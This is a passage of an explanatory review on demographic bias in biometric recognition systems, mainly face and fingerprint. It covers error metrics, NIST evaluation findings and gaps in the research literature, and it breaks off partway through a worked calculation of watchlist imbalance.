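# Demographic bias in biometric recognition: which modalities, algorithms and covariates research has covered

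## How biometric systems work and how demographic bias in them is measured

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from bodily or behavioural traits such as the face, fingerprint, iris or voice. The trait a system uses is its modality. Governments use biometric recognition at borders, in criminal investigations and for national identity schemes, and many people use it to unlock their phones. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest system, India's Aadhaar, held data on about 1.25 billion people in 2020.

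All biometric systems make mistakes, and some make more of them for one demographic group than for another. Drozdowski and colleagues call an algorithm biased when it works significantly differently for different demographic groups, favouring some and disadvantaging others. Bias in this sense does not imply intent. Most of the research has been on the face, and most of that has been on one task, checking that a person is who they claim to be. Biometric systems also perform other tasks, and each part of a system can fail in its own way.

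### From the sensor to the decision

At an automated passport gate, a camera photographs a traveller, and the picture is the sample. A detection algorithm finds the face in it. (For fingerprints and irises, the equivalent step is segmentation, which separates the ridges or the iris from the rest of the image.) Presentation attack detection, or PAD, checks that the face is real and not an impostor's photograph or mask. A quality assessment algorithm scores how useful the picture is for recognition, and if the score is low, the gate tries again. A feature extractor, now usually a neural network, then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The gate makes a second template from the passport photograph, and a comparison algorithm calculates a similarity score for the two. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator set in advance, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveller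 goes to an officer.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, drew much the same pipeline for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies and universities submit. They drew it because people arguing publicly about bias rarely specified which component was at fault. In their example, a camera's field of view is too narrow and cuts off the top of a tall person's head. The system could then reject that person at almost any stage, and its owner would have to work out where the problem began. The order of the stages varies between systems, and some have no PAD or quality check.

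A biometric system may turn someone away before making any comparison. ISO/IEC's *A study of the differential impact of demographic factors* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies, has separate terms for failing to acquire a usable sample and failing to enrol a person. ISO/IEC defines error rates over completed comparisons, so they exclude anyone whose fingerprints the sensor cannot read. Grother and colleagues instead gave any comparison with a failed extraction a similarity score of zero, which raises the measured false rejection rate and lowers the false acceptance rate. A group with worn fingerprints could therefore have a low false rejection rate under the first convention and a high one under the second.

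Unlike a recognition system, a classifier labels one sample, for example with a sex or an age band, and does not try to establish who the person is. Recognition always compares two samples, so it involves the demographic traits of up to two people. Grother and colleagues complained that two studies showing that gender classifiers did poorly on Black women had become standard evidence against face recognition, although neither study tested a recognition algorithm.

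Biometric recognition takes two forms, verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one check of a claimed identity, as at a passport gate or on a phone. Identification searches a database, called the gallery, for matches to a sample, called the probe. Some searches return every entry that scores above a threshold, as when a casino looks for gamblers it has banned. Others, including many that detectives run, return a fixed number of the closest entries whatever their scores, and a person then reviews the candidates.

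### Two errors and one threshold

To test a verification algorithm, a researcher runs it on a large number of pairs of samples. Mated comparisons pair two samples from the same person, and non-mated comparisons pair samples from two different people. (Older papers write "genuine" and "impostor".) Each kind can produce one kind of error. For a threshold T:

- false match rate, FMR(T) = non-mated comparisons scoring T or higher ÷ all non-mated comparisons
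- false non-match rate, FNMR(T) = mated comparisons scoring below T ÷ all mated comparisons

Iris algorithms traditionally compute a dissimilarity score, so there the inequalities run the other way.

When the operator raises T, fewer strangers score high enough to pass, so the FMR falls. But some mated pairs that used to pass now score below T, so the FNMR rises. The algorithm and the scores stay the same. As long as the scores of strangers and mated pairs overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and the operator has to choose which one to tolerate.

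Identification has counterparts to both rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right entry. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports both for the algorithm behind the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 people from a 2022 dataset and searched for them among about 180,000 images, mostly police custody photographs. The 401 people had been recruited through acting and extras agencies and the police cadets.

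| Threshold | Hit rate, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The second and third columns show the trade-off. The other three show why it is hard to give a single figure for an algorithm's bias, since the gap between groups changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects is well over a hundred times the rate for White subjects, though this ratio is very uncertain because the standard error on the White rate is as large as the rate itself. At 0.75 the ratio is ten, and at 0.70 it is between four and five. At 0.90 no group has any false positives, but the groups then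 differ in how often the system misses a true match, with hit rates of 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

An operator's goals partly determine which errors it prefers. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces complained that a more accurate version of the national system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the version they knew was biased.

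### What a factor of ten means

Suppose a tester runs 100,000 non-mated comparisons within group A and another 100,000 within group B, all at one threshold. Group A produces 10 false matches and group B produces 100, so the FMR is 0.01% for A and 0.1% for B. This gap is a false positive differential. The current standard, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), allows testers to state it as a difference, here 0.09 percentage points, or as a ratio, here a factor of ten. The same gap can sound negligible as a difference but alarming as a ratio. Grother and colleagues found that the false positive rates of face algorithms often vary between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. A false negative differential compares FNMRs in the same way.

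In the example, a stranger who picks up a locked phone gets in once in 10,000 attempts if the stranger and the owner both belong to group A, and once in 1,000 if both belong to group B. The owner in group B doesn't notice the weaker protection because the phone still opens for her, and it harms her only if a stranger tries to unlock it. Grother and colleagues point out that impostors almost never try to get past some access control systems, and for those systems only the false non-match rate matters.

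The same rates are too high for a police search. Searching a gallery of 100,000 people takes 100,000 comparisons, so a probe from group A would falsely match about 10 people in a gallery of its own group, and a probe from group B about 100. Large searches therefore need a much stricter threshold, at which the FMR roughly equals the tolerable FPIR divided by the size of the gallery. With a million people enrolled and one false alarm allowed per hundred searches, the FMR has to be about one in a hundred million. If group B's FMR were still ten times group A's at that threshold, which it might not be, group A would have one false alarm per hundred searches and group B about ten.

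A false match can harm somebody in the database, who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory notes that it does no direct harm to the unknown person in the probe image.

When detectives search without a threshold, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, every time. Grother and colleagues call false positive differentials immaterial for this use. The differentials don't change the length of the list, but they can still affect who is on it. The National Physical Laboratory ran searches for people who were not in the database, with equal numbers of probes from each group. Without a threshold, Black women were 20% of the top-ranked candidates and White men 13%. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37% and 4%, although only about a third of the searches returned anyone. The demographic mix of the probes matters at least as much. When the laboratory reweighted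 the probes to match arrest figures, White men became the largest group among the false candidates at that threshold, with 29%, and Black women fell to 9%.

### Who is paired with whom

The worked example deliberately paired people within their own group. Testers used to pair strangers at random, but random strangers usually differ in sex, age or race, which makes them easy for face algorithms to tell apart. In a 2019 experiment with 363 volunteers, 11 cameras and one leading commercial algorithm, John Howard, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury found false match rates about a hundred times higher when the two people shared age, sex and race than under random pairing, according to a summary by Grother and colleagues. If an operator calibrates a threshold on random pairs, impostors who resemble their targets demographically will get through far more often than the calibrated rate.

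Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, repeated the exercise with five commercial face algorithms, one commercial iris algorithm and 333 volunteers. All five face algorithms gave higher scores to strangers of the same gender and race than to strangers who differed in both, but the iris algorithm did not. A single algorithm is weak evidence about iris recognition in general, but the result shows that the effect is not inevitable in biometrics.

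Searches can put men and women at different risk of a false match even if the algorithm is equally accurate within each sex. *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a wanted list that is mostly male. A man who is not on the list is more likely to be falsely matched than a woman who is not on it, because the list holds more people who look like him.

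### Differential performance and differential outcomes

The 2019 paper also introduced two terms to the field. Differential performance means that the distributions of similarity scores differ between groups. Differential outcomes means that the error rates differ at a given threshold. Suppose the highest score between any two different people is 0.6 in group A and 0.7 in group B, which is differential performance. At a threshold of 0.8, neither group has false matches, so there is no differential outcome in false matches. At a threshold of 0.65, there is a differential outcome because only group B has false matches.

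Grother and colleagues treat differences in scores as inconsequential until they change a decision, and experts quoted in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021) make the same distinction when they ask what users experience. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) prefers outcomes because a working system needs its threshold in advance. But thresholds change, and a difference in scores that is harmless at one threshold may affect decisions at another. Kotwal and Marcel (2025) add in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* that groups can have similar error rates despite quite different score distributions, or different error rates even when their scores overlap to a similar degree.

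Outcomes for different groups are comparable only at a common threshold. Most deployed systems use one threshold for everybody, but Grother and colleagues found that most academic studies fix the false match rate and compare false non-matches at that rate. In the worked example, this would mean raising the threshold for group B alone until it had only 10 false matches. The results would no longer show the tenfold difference in false matches, and part of it would appear instead as extra false rejections in group B, at a threshold that no real gate uses.

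The terminology has since changed. Sirotin (2021), one of the three who coined the terms, used "differential performance" for match outcomes and "latent differentials" for scores. The 2024 ISO/IEC standard likewise applies "differential performance" to error rates and has a separate term for differences in scores. Readers therefore have to check a paper's date and definition to know what it means by "differential performance".

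### Covariates and the grid

A covariate is anything about the person or the setting that may affect how well the system works. Drozdowski and colleagues sort covariates into three kinds. Demographic covariates are attributes such as sex, race and age. Subject-specific covariates concern what a person does or wears, such as pose, expression, glasses, make-up or pressure on a fingerprint sensor. Environmental covariates include lighting and image resolution.

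The kinds of covariate are distinct in principle but overlap in data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the example of a badly lit booth that under-exposes dark-skinned people, so that an environmental fault produces a demographic difference in false negatives. Manual labour wears down fingerprints, and whether this mainly affects men or women depends on the country, according to the 2021 ISO/IEC report. The same report notes that women are shorter on average, so an apparent effect of sex may really be an effect of the camera's height. Recording sex and race also raises problems.

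Drozdowski and colleagues catalogued the literature by modality, algorithm and covariate, and any study can be classified this way. Three of the studies above would be classified as follows.

| Study | Modality | Algorithm | Covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grother and colleagues | face | verification and identification | sex, race or country of birth, age |
| Howard and colleagues | face, iris | one-to-one comparison (scores) | gender, race |
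| National Physical Laboratory | face | identification | gender, ethnicity, age |

Seven modalities (face, fingerprint, iris, voice, vein, palm and gait), six types of algorithm (verification, identification, classification, segmentation with feature extraction, quality assessment and PAD) and three covariates form a grid of 126 cells, not counting combined groups such as older Black women. A filled cell means only that someone has studied that combination, and the study may have reported only false positives or only false negatives. In 2019 Grother and colleagues measured much larger differences in false positives than in false negatives, but found that most reports dealt only with false negatives.

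## What the surveys of the field have counted

The 2020 survey by Drozdowski and colleagues is still the fullest attempt to fill in this grid. One table lists the studies they found, with a one-line finding for each, and a second lists attempts to reduce bias. They drew six trends from the first table but published no totals. Counting the rows by hand mostly confirms these trends and reveals some patterns that they leave out.

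### What the survey took in

The survey covers bias in algorithms, not the biases of the people who build and use them. It includes only demographic covariates and excludes research on ageing, which concerns how one person's face or fingerprint changes over the years until an old template no longer matches well. "Age" in the table should therefore mean a comparison between age groups. The exclusion isn't complete, since two of the six ageing studies to which the survey refers readers are also in the table.

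Drozdowski and colleagues found that researchers used "gender" and "sex" interchangeably, as well as "race" and "ethnicity". They chose to use "sex" and "race", so a row marked "race" may refer to a study of skin tone or country of origin. They do not report their databases, search terms or inclusion criteria, so readers cannot repeat the search or tell whether a gap exists because studies were overlooked, excluded or never written.

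Four of the six trends concern coverage. Most studies use the face, and most of the rest use fingerprints. Most test recognition, chiefly verification, while fewer examine quality assessment or classification and very few examine PAD. Researchers consider sex the most often of the covariates, then race, then age. The other two trends concern methods. Many studies reported overall accuracy without separating false positives from false negatives, and many tested commercial systems or used closed databases, so other researchers may be unable to check the results.

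### Fifty-four rows by modality and algorithm

The first table has 54 rows. Many list more than one algorithm, so the algorithm columns below add up to 69.

| Modality | Rows | Verification | Identification | Quality | Classification | PAD | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 39 | 32 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Fingerprint | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Palmprint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
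| Finger vein | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole body | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 54 | 42 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

(The whole-body row is a study of pedestrian detection, which is not biometric recognition in the usual sense.)

Quality assessment ranks second among algorithms in the table's totals, but 10 of its 12 rows concern fingerprints. Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because reliable standardised quality measures existed for fingerprints but not yet for faces. The fingerprint literature is also less one-sided than its reputation suggests, since all ten rows include quality assessment but eight also include verification.

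All five identification rows are face studies, and each also tests verification. According to the survey, bias in identification is hard to study because the errors also depend on who is in the database, and a police database reflects past arrests. A researcher who finds more false matches for one group has to work out how much of the difference comes from the database.

The survey's table has no rows for voice or gait. The survey cites a well-known 1998 study of speaker recognition, but for its finding that some individuals are harder to recognise than others, which does not concern demographic groups. The only finger vein study is by Drozdowski and several of his co-authors on the survey, and without it the table would not cover vein recognition.

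### Sex, race and age within each modality

The same 54 rows divide by covariate as follows. One face row is not counted under any of the three headings because the survey describes its covariates only as the attribute labels from CelebA, a database of celebrity photographs.

| Modality | Rows | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 39 | 25 | 30 | 18 |
| Fingerprint | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
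| Palmprint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finger vein | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Iris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole body | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 54 | 33 | 31 | 28 |

The survey states that studies "predominantly" considered sex, which overstates a lead of two rows over race, 33 to 31. Among the face rows, 30 list race and 25 list sex. Sex leads overall because of the other 15 rows, of which eight list sex and only one lists race.

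That single row is a fingerprint study by Yoon and colleagues. All the other research on race in the table is on faces. Drozdowski and colleagues think press coverage may explain the attention to race. Four of them later gave another reason in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems*: differences in face recognition tend to fall along lines that society already treats as sensitive, while those in fingerprint or vein recognition do not necessarily. This is plausible, but the table offers little support for the second half, because it includes only one fingerprint study on race.

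Age is the least studied covariate in the table as a whole and for the face. The order is reversed for fingerprints, the second most studied modality, where age is the most studied covariate and race the least.

The 54 rows fill at most 23 of the grid's 126 cells, assuming that a study which lists two algorithms and two covariates examined all four pairings. Face fills 12 of its 18 cells, fingerprint 6, finger vein and palm 2 each, and iris 1. Ten of the 23 filled cells have only one row each, while face verification has 23 rows on sex, 24 on race and 17 on age. No row covers face detection, sex in face quality assessment, or age in face PAD or face classification.

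Some empty cells matter more than others. Hardly anyone uses gait to estimate a person's age at a border, for instance, so the lack of a study on it does little harm. The table also has no row for fingerprint identification under any covariate, which is a more serious gap because police forces and national identity schemes depend on it.

Studies of combined groups are even rarer. Twelve rows list all three covariates, but a study can compare men with women and old with young without looking at older women. Only eight of the 54 one-line findings mention a combined group, such as dark-skinned women or Asian women. All eight are from face studies, four of them about classifiers. One-line findings can omit details, so the true number of intersectional studies may be higher.

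### What one row can stand for

The survey gives each study one row, whatever its size. ISO/IEC (2021) describes two of the face studies in more detail than the survey does. Beveridge and colleagues tested three algorithms on photographs of 351 students and staff from one American university. Klare and colleagues tested six on 102,942 police mugshots, selected from about a million so that the groups differed in one attribute and were roughly alike in the others. The 2019 NIST evaluation by Grother and colleagues covered more than a hundred algorithms, and it also fills one row. Weighing evidence by the number of rows would therefore give all three studies equal weight.

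Some rows are not separate studies. One is a meta-analysis, so the studies it pools could also have their own rows. Another combines two papers by Galbally and colleagues. Six first authors have two rows each, and the survey lists the same finding for both fingerprint studies by Modi and colleagues, that quality and performance are lower for the elderly. The two studies amount to one piece of evidence if they used the same fingerprints.

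Shared data is a wider problem, and it is easier to see in a later review by Kotwal and Marcel, which lists the datasets used. Their table of studies on the causes of bias in face recognition has 44 rows, 15 of which use MORPH, a face database built for research on ageing. Those 15 rows cover 13 studies, because some studies fill two rows. If the photographs in MORPH happened to be under-exposed for one group, all 13 studies could report a similar difference between groups, and a reader who counted studies would mistake it for independent confirmation.

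Some of the 2020 survey's labels are also questionable. It lists the study by Buolamwini and Gebru under "sex and race classification", with race as the only covariate. According to Kotwal and Marcel, the study tested commercial gender classifiers on faces grouped by skin type and found the lowest accuracy for darker-skinned women. By that description, the algorithm is sex classification alone, and sex should be listed as a covariate. Three more face studies in the table lack sex as a covariate although their findings concern women or girls. With those four entries corrected, race leads sex by only 30 to 29 among the face studies, and sex leads race by 37 to 31 overall. The order of the top two covariates therefore depends on how four studies are labelled. No plausible relabelling would much change the concentration of race research on the face, which accounts for 30 of the 31 studies that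 cover race.

The counts also don't show whether studies agree. Two of the fingerprint studies counted under sex found better samples from men, but one measured better recognition for men and the other for women. The survey acknowledges that most datasets were small, experimental set-ups differed, and few studies properly separated demographic effects from pose or lighting. Bias could also enter at an early stage, such as image capture, and carry through to the stage that the researchers measured.

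### Studies that try to reduce bias

The survey's second table is more lopsided than the first. Of its 28 rows, 24 cover the face, 2 cover fingerprints and 2 cover people in unconstrained images. None covers iris, voice, vein, palm or gait.

| Algorithm | Rows that measure bias (of 54) | Rows that try to reduce it (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 42 | 19 |
| Identification | 5 | 7 |
| Classification | 7 | 9 |
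| Quality assessment | 12 | 1 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| PAD | 2 | 0 |

For identification and classification, more rows list studies that try to reduce bias than studies that measure it. This is understandable, because a researcher who proposes a new training method can report both verification and identification results from the same trained network with little extra work. Measuring bias in a realistic search requires a realistic database, which is much harder to get. For quality assessment, many studies measure bias but almost none try to reduce it.

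Both fingerprint rows in the table cover methods that compensate for the growth of a child's fingerprint, either by enlarging the stored print or by rescaling the image before processing it. The table lists no attempts to correct differences in fingerprint recognition between men and women or between racial groups, or to help elderly people with worn prints.

The two tables list 54 and 28 studies. Ten studies appear in both, since researchers often measure a bias and then propose a way to reduce it, so the tables cover 72 distinct studies.

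Kotwal and Marcel's list of remedies for face recognition extends to 2025 and has 40 rows, 21 of them dated 2021 or later. Six change the training data or the input images, 21 change how the network learns, and 13 adjust a finished system's templates, scores or thresholds. Many again share test data, with 18 of the 40 using Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a benchmark of face photographs sorted by race. A common benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but good results on RFW show only that these methods can narrow racial gaps on one set of photographs, not across different populations. Kotwal and Marcel also warn that the methods differ in network size and training data, so comparisons may not be fair even on the same benchmark.

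Most of these methods also address one attribute at a time. Kotwal and Marcel write that in most cases it is unclear whether narrowing the gap between men and women widens the gap between ethnic groups, because few researchers have checked.

### Later reviews and how they searched

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2020 count across modalities. Each later review covers less of the field or covers it differently, and some rely on the 2020 survey to describe it.

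| Review | Modalities | How its authors chose the material | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdowski and colleagues, 2020 | all | no search procedure described | ageing left out |
| ISO/IEC, 2021 | face, fingerprint, iris | only modalities with quantitative evidence | disease, injury and religious or cultural norms left out |
| *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* | all in principle | workshops and 27 questionnaires | opinions rather than a count |
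| CREST, about 2022 | all in principle | search of two databases | 23 papers |
| Kotwal and Marcel, 2025 | face | broad review, no count across tasks | age mostly set aside |

ISO/IEC aimed to describe known effects, so its report included a modality only if someone had already quantified them for that modality. That rule is sensible for a technical report, but it means the report cannot be used to find gaps, because it omits any modality that nobody has studied. ISO/IEC applied the same rule to demographic factors. It noted that there are potentially infinitely many, and covered only age, ethnicity, and gender or sex because research on those existed.

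All eight face studies that ISO/IEC discusses are also in the 2020 table. The ISO/IEC iris chapter, however, draws on material that the table lacks, from Canada's NEXUS border programme and from IREX IX, a 2018 NIST evaluation of iris recognition. The table has no row for iris recognition, only one for iris PAD. At least one of its empty cells was empty because Drozdowski and colleagues had missed or excluded something, and the same may be true of others.

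CREST, a British centre for security research, published the only review of the five with a documented search. The page is undated, but the reviewers consulted some of its sources in October 2022. They searched Web of Science, a general index of academic journals and proceedings, and PsycInfo, an index of psychology. The searches produced 80 papers, and the reference lists of selected articles added 10. After screening titles and abstracts, the reviewers read 28 papers in full and kept 23. The 2020 table has more than twice as many rows, even though it is two years older and the field was growing. The difference must come from the search and the criteria. CREST was interested in "emerging" biometrics, and a psychology index is unlikely to include much of the work that engineers present at computer vision conferences.

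Some of CREST's searches included the words "disability" and "sexuality", but no paper on either met the criteria. The search was so narrow that this is weak evidence that no such research exists. The other reviews would not have found it either, because ISO/IEC excluded disease and injury from the start and the 2020 survey has no column for disability. However, some of the experts consulted for *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* warned about people whose disabilities prevent them from using common biometric systems.

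That expert survey came from two half-day workshops that the European Association for Biometrics held in March 2021. More than 120 people registered and 27 answered the questionnaire, all of them already aware of the debate. The resulting paper reports that the vast majority of work on fairness in biometrics concerns the face, and that behavioural traits in particular still need investigation. The paper cites the 2020 survey for the claim, and four of the paper's five authors also wrote that survey, so the two are not independent sources.

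*Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google staff about unequal security for different users, also restated the survey's trends as a description of current research, although they were four years old by then. It also overstated what the survey had found, first stating that attack detection had "yet to be investigated", although the survey listed two studies of it.

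Kotwal and Marcel published the most thorough of the later reviews in August 2025, but it covers only one modality, the face, and essentially one task, recognition. They excluded face detection, image quality, expression recognition and the estimation of attributes such as age. They focus on race and ethnicity but also cover gender. They discuss age only where it bears directly on their argument, because a person's age changes and the subject has its own established literature. These limits are reasonable for a review that was already long, but they mean that the best recent account of the field adds detail to the part that was already best covered in 2020. *Trustworthy AI in Biometrics* covers more modalities (face, fingerprint and iris) but discusses bias alongside privacy, governance and accountability.

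### The gaps listed in 2020 and what became of them

Drozdowski and colleagues ended their survey with a list of gaps in the research. They called work on modalities other than the face urgent and bias in identification an important subject for future work. Researchers had done little theoretical work. They had mostly adopted the simplest definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, and had not proved that methods for reducing bias would work. Few studies separated demographic effects from confounders or examined combined demographic groups. Independent benchmarks existed only for recognition, and all the datasets designed for research on bias were of faces. The last gap they listed was the influence of human bias on how people design, use and perceive biometric systems.

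Progress since the 2020 survey has been uneven, with confounders probably getting the most new attention, at least for the face. Kotwal and Marcel list seven studies of traits such as hairstyle, facial hair and covered parts of the face, all from 2022 or later. They conclude that some differences between groups may come from these traits and that researchers should be slow to attribute those differences to sex or race. They still call for datasets with enough labels to vary one factor at a time, much as the 2020 survey did.

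Definitions have also changed, and researchers have proposed several formulas that condense the differences between groups into one number. The 2024 ISO/IEC standard specifies how testers should report differences by group but, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, doesn't choose a formula. Two studies can therefore both follow the standard and still not be comparable on a single scale. This progress is in measurement, and nothing in the later reviews suggests that anyone has supplied the proofs that Drozdowski and colleagues wanted.

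Research on fingerprints has advanced more slowly. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (2022) reported that most work on fairness in biometrics still lacked a standard definition and a statistical test. Kleidermacher and colleagues counted only six papers in its review of related work. In *A large-scale operational study of fingerprint quality and demographics*, Galbally, Cepilovs and colleagues (2024) described the earlier research as a few initial works on small sets of data. They judged the evidence still insufficient to say how sex, age or the choice of finger affects quality, and therefore accuracy. The 2020 table had ten fingerprint rows, so the criticism is more about the size of the studies than their number.

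There was similarly little research on fairness in presentation attack detection (PAD). Kleidermacher and colleagues report that a 2022 study of face PAD found only two earlier papers on the subject. They say this is because most public PAD datasets do not record the sex, race or other demographic traits of the people in them. The 2022 study had to combine six datasets and add labels by hand.

Kotwal and Marcel wrote in 2025 that identification is still comparatively under-explored, and they cite only a few recent studies of it, mainly of blurred or low-resolution images. Their list of open problems includes combined demographic groups, datasets and confounders, all of which were already listed in 2020. The experts consulted in 2021 proposed that standards should include tests of human fairness, for instance of officers who check passports by eye, but none of the later reviews takes up this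 proposal.

Researchers also have new kinds of systems to test. Kotwal and Marcel add compressed networks that run on phones, and remote identity checks in which a customer sends a bank a selfie and a photograph of a document. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* measures gender and ethnicity bias in face verification by general-purpose models that accept both images and text. Drozdowski and colleagues' classification of algorithms has no separate category for these models, which were not built for biometrics and can be prompted to verify a face, guess an age or judge a photograph's quality.

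## Face verification and identification

Face verification is the best-covered area of this research, which began with the other-race effect, a finding from psychology that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. In 2011 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues looked for the same effect in algorithms entered in a 2006 NIST competition. They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western combination recognised Caucasian faces more accurately than East Asian faces, and the East Asian combination did the opposite.

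Training data is the obvious explanation, since developers train on the faces available to them, which tend to be local. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a rough guide to the racial mix of its training data. They saw the effect again in 2019, when East Asian faces had some of the highest false match rates overall, but a number of algorithms from China had low rates on them, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces.

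Results published by Klare and colleagues in 2012 suggest that training data is only part of the explanation. On the police photographs described earlier, they tested three commercial algorithms, two that needed no training and one that they could train. The commercial and untrained algorithms were all less accurate on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Because the untrained algorithms had not learned from any faces, part of the difference probably comes from the photographs, the faces or the algorithm's design. Training the last algorithm on only one race or age group made it more accurate on that group. According to Kotwal and Marcel, balancing the training data helped under-represented groups but did not close the gaps, so Klare and colleagues proposed keeping several algorithms, each trained on a different group, and choosing between them for each face.

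Kotwal and Marcel also review later studies in which balancing the training data did not remove demographic gaps. Albiero and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of men and women did not reduce the gap between them. Wang and colleagues got a similar result for race. Gwilliam and colleagues narrowed racial gaps more by training mostly on African faces than by balancing the groups.

### The 2019 NIST evaluation

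NIST's 2019 report, NISTIR 8280, is still the main reference for the size of demographic gaps in face recognition accuracy. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other photographs they used country of birth as a stand-in and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

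False matches are rare at realistic thresholds, so measuring them for small groups requires a very large number of comparisons. In one experiment, NIST compared every photograph in a set of about 442,000 with every photograph in another set of similar size, for a total of 195 billion comparisons. It used the threshold that had produced a false match rate of 0.003% on mugshots of different people.

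The tenfold to hundredfold gaps mentioned earlier are all in false positives. False negative rates usually differed less than threefold between groups. In the good-quality immigration photographs, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false positive rates, and people born in Eastern Europe had the lowest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates. For most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, a smaller effect than race had. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly, and women over 65 often had the highest rates of all (NIST, 2019, annex).

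False negatives followed a less regular pattern. They depended heavily on the photographs and on the algorithm, with overall rates ranging from under 0.5% to over 10% across algorithms. In border photographs, which airports take quickly and in poor conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the most false negatives. In mugshots, Black people had the fewest. Grother and colleagues caution that the mugshot result may be unrelated to race, because the time between a person's two photographs could differ between groups.

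A difference in how thresholds were set may help explain why the mugshot result seems to contradict Klare and colleagues, who found lower accuracy for Black people on the same kind of photograph. Klare and colleagues compared groups at a fixed false match rate, which turns a group's surplus of false matches into false non-matches, as in the earlier worked example. Grother and colleagues used one threshold for everybody, so an algorithm that gives higher scores to all pairs of Black faces would show more false matches but fewer false non-matches for them. According to Grother and colleagues, researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and their collaborators found this pattern among African Americans when they ran four algorithms on mugshots. Algorithms also changed a lot between 2012 and 2019, so the difference in thresholds can only be part of the explanation.

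Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences they found. They left out skin tone and used no images from the internet or surveillance video.

### The most accurate algorithms now

NIST still tests new algorithms, now under the name Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). In September 2026, a trade press article, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026), reported new leaders in the verification results but persistent differences between groups. NIST's slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describe the leading algorithms as very accurate but generally uneven in how they distribute errors. The affected groups are largely the same as in 2019: Asian and African people, women, the old and the very young. False positive gaps are still much larger than false negative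 gaps.

The slides include results for one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of one in 33,000. The actual rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. An automated gate using this algorithm and threshold would therefore let a Nigerian woman over 65 through about once in 72 attempts if she presented the passports of randomly chosen women from the same group. These figures come from good-quality portraits, so better cameras would not necessarily help.

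NIST attributes the gaps to developers not training on diverse enough faces and not training their algorithms to have equal false positive rates. Incentives partly explain the second cause. In 2019 Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to show low false negative rates, and promised results that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. NIST now publishes each verification algorithm's best and worst false match rates across combinations of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. Some developers have reduced their gaps since 2019. NIST attributes gaps in false negative rates more to problems with photography, which better equipment and procedures can fix.

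### How the make-up of a database changes a person's risk

In identification, the demographic makeup of the database can also make risk unequal. In an earlier example, a mostly male wanted list puts innocent men at greater risk of a false match than innocent women. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) calculated the size of this "watchlist imbalance effect" and tested it.

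Suppose a gallery holds 9,000 men and 1,000 women. The algorithm falsely matches two different men once in 100,000 comparisons, two different women equally often, and a man with a woman once in a million. In verification, men and women therefore have the same false match rate. But if police search the gallery for a man who is not in it, the expected number of false matches is about 0.09, compared with about 0.02 for a woman, because the gallery holds more men.

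1. The chance that he does not match a given man is 0.99999, so the chance that he matches none of the 9,000 men is 0.99999^9,000, or about 0.914.
2. The chance that he matches none of the 1,000 women is 0.999999^1,000, or about 0.999.
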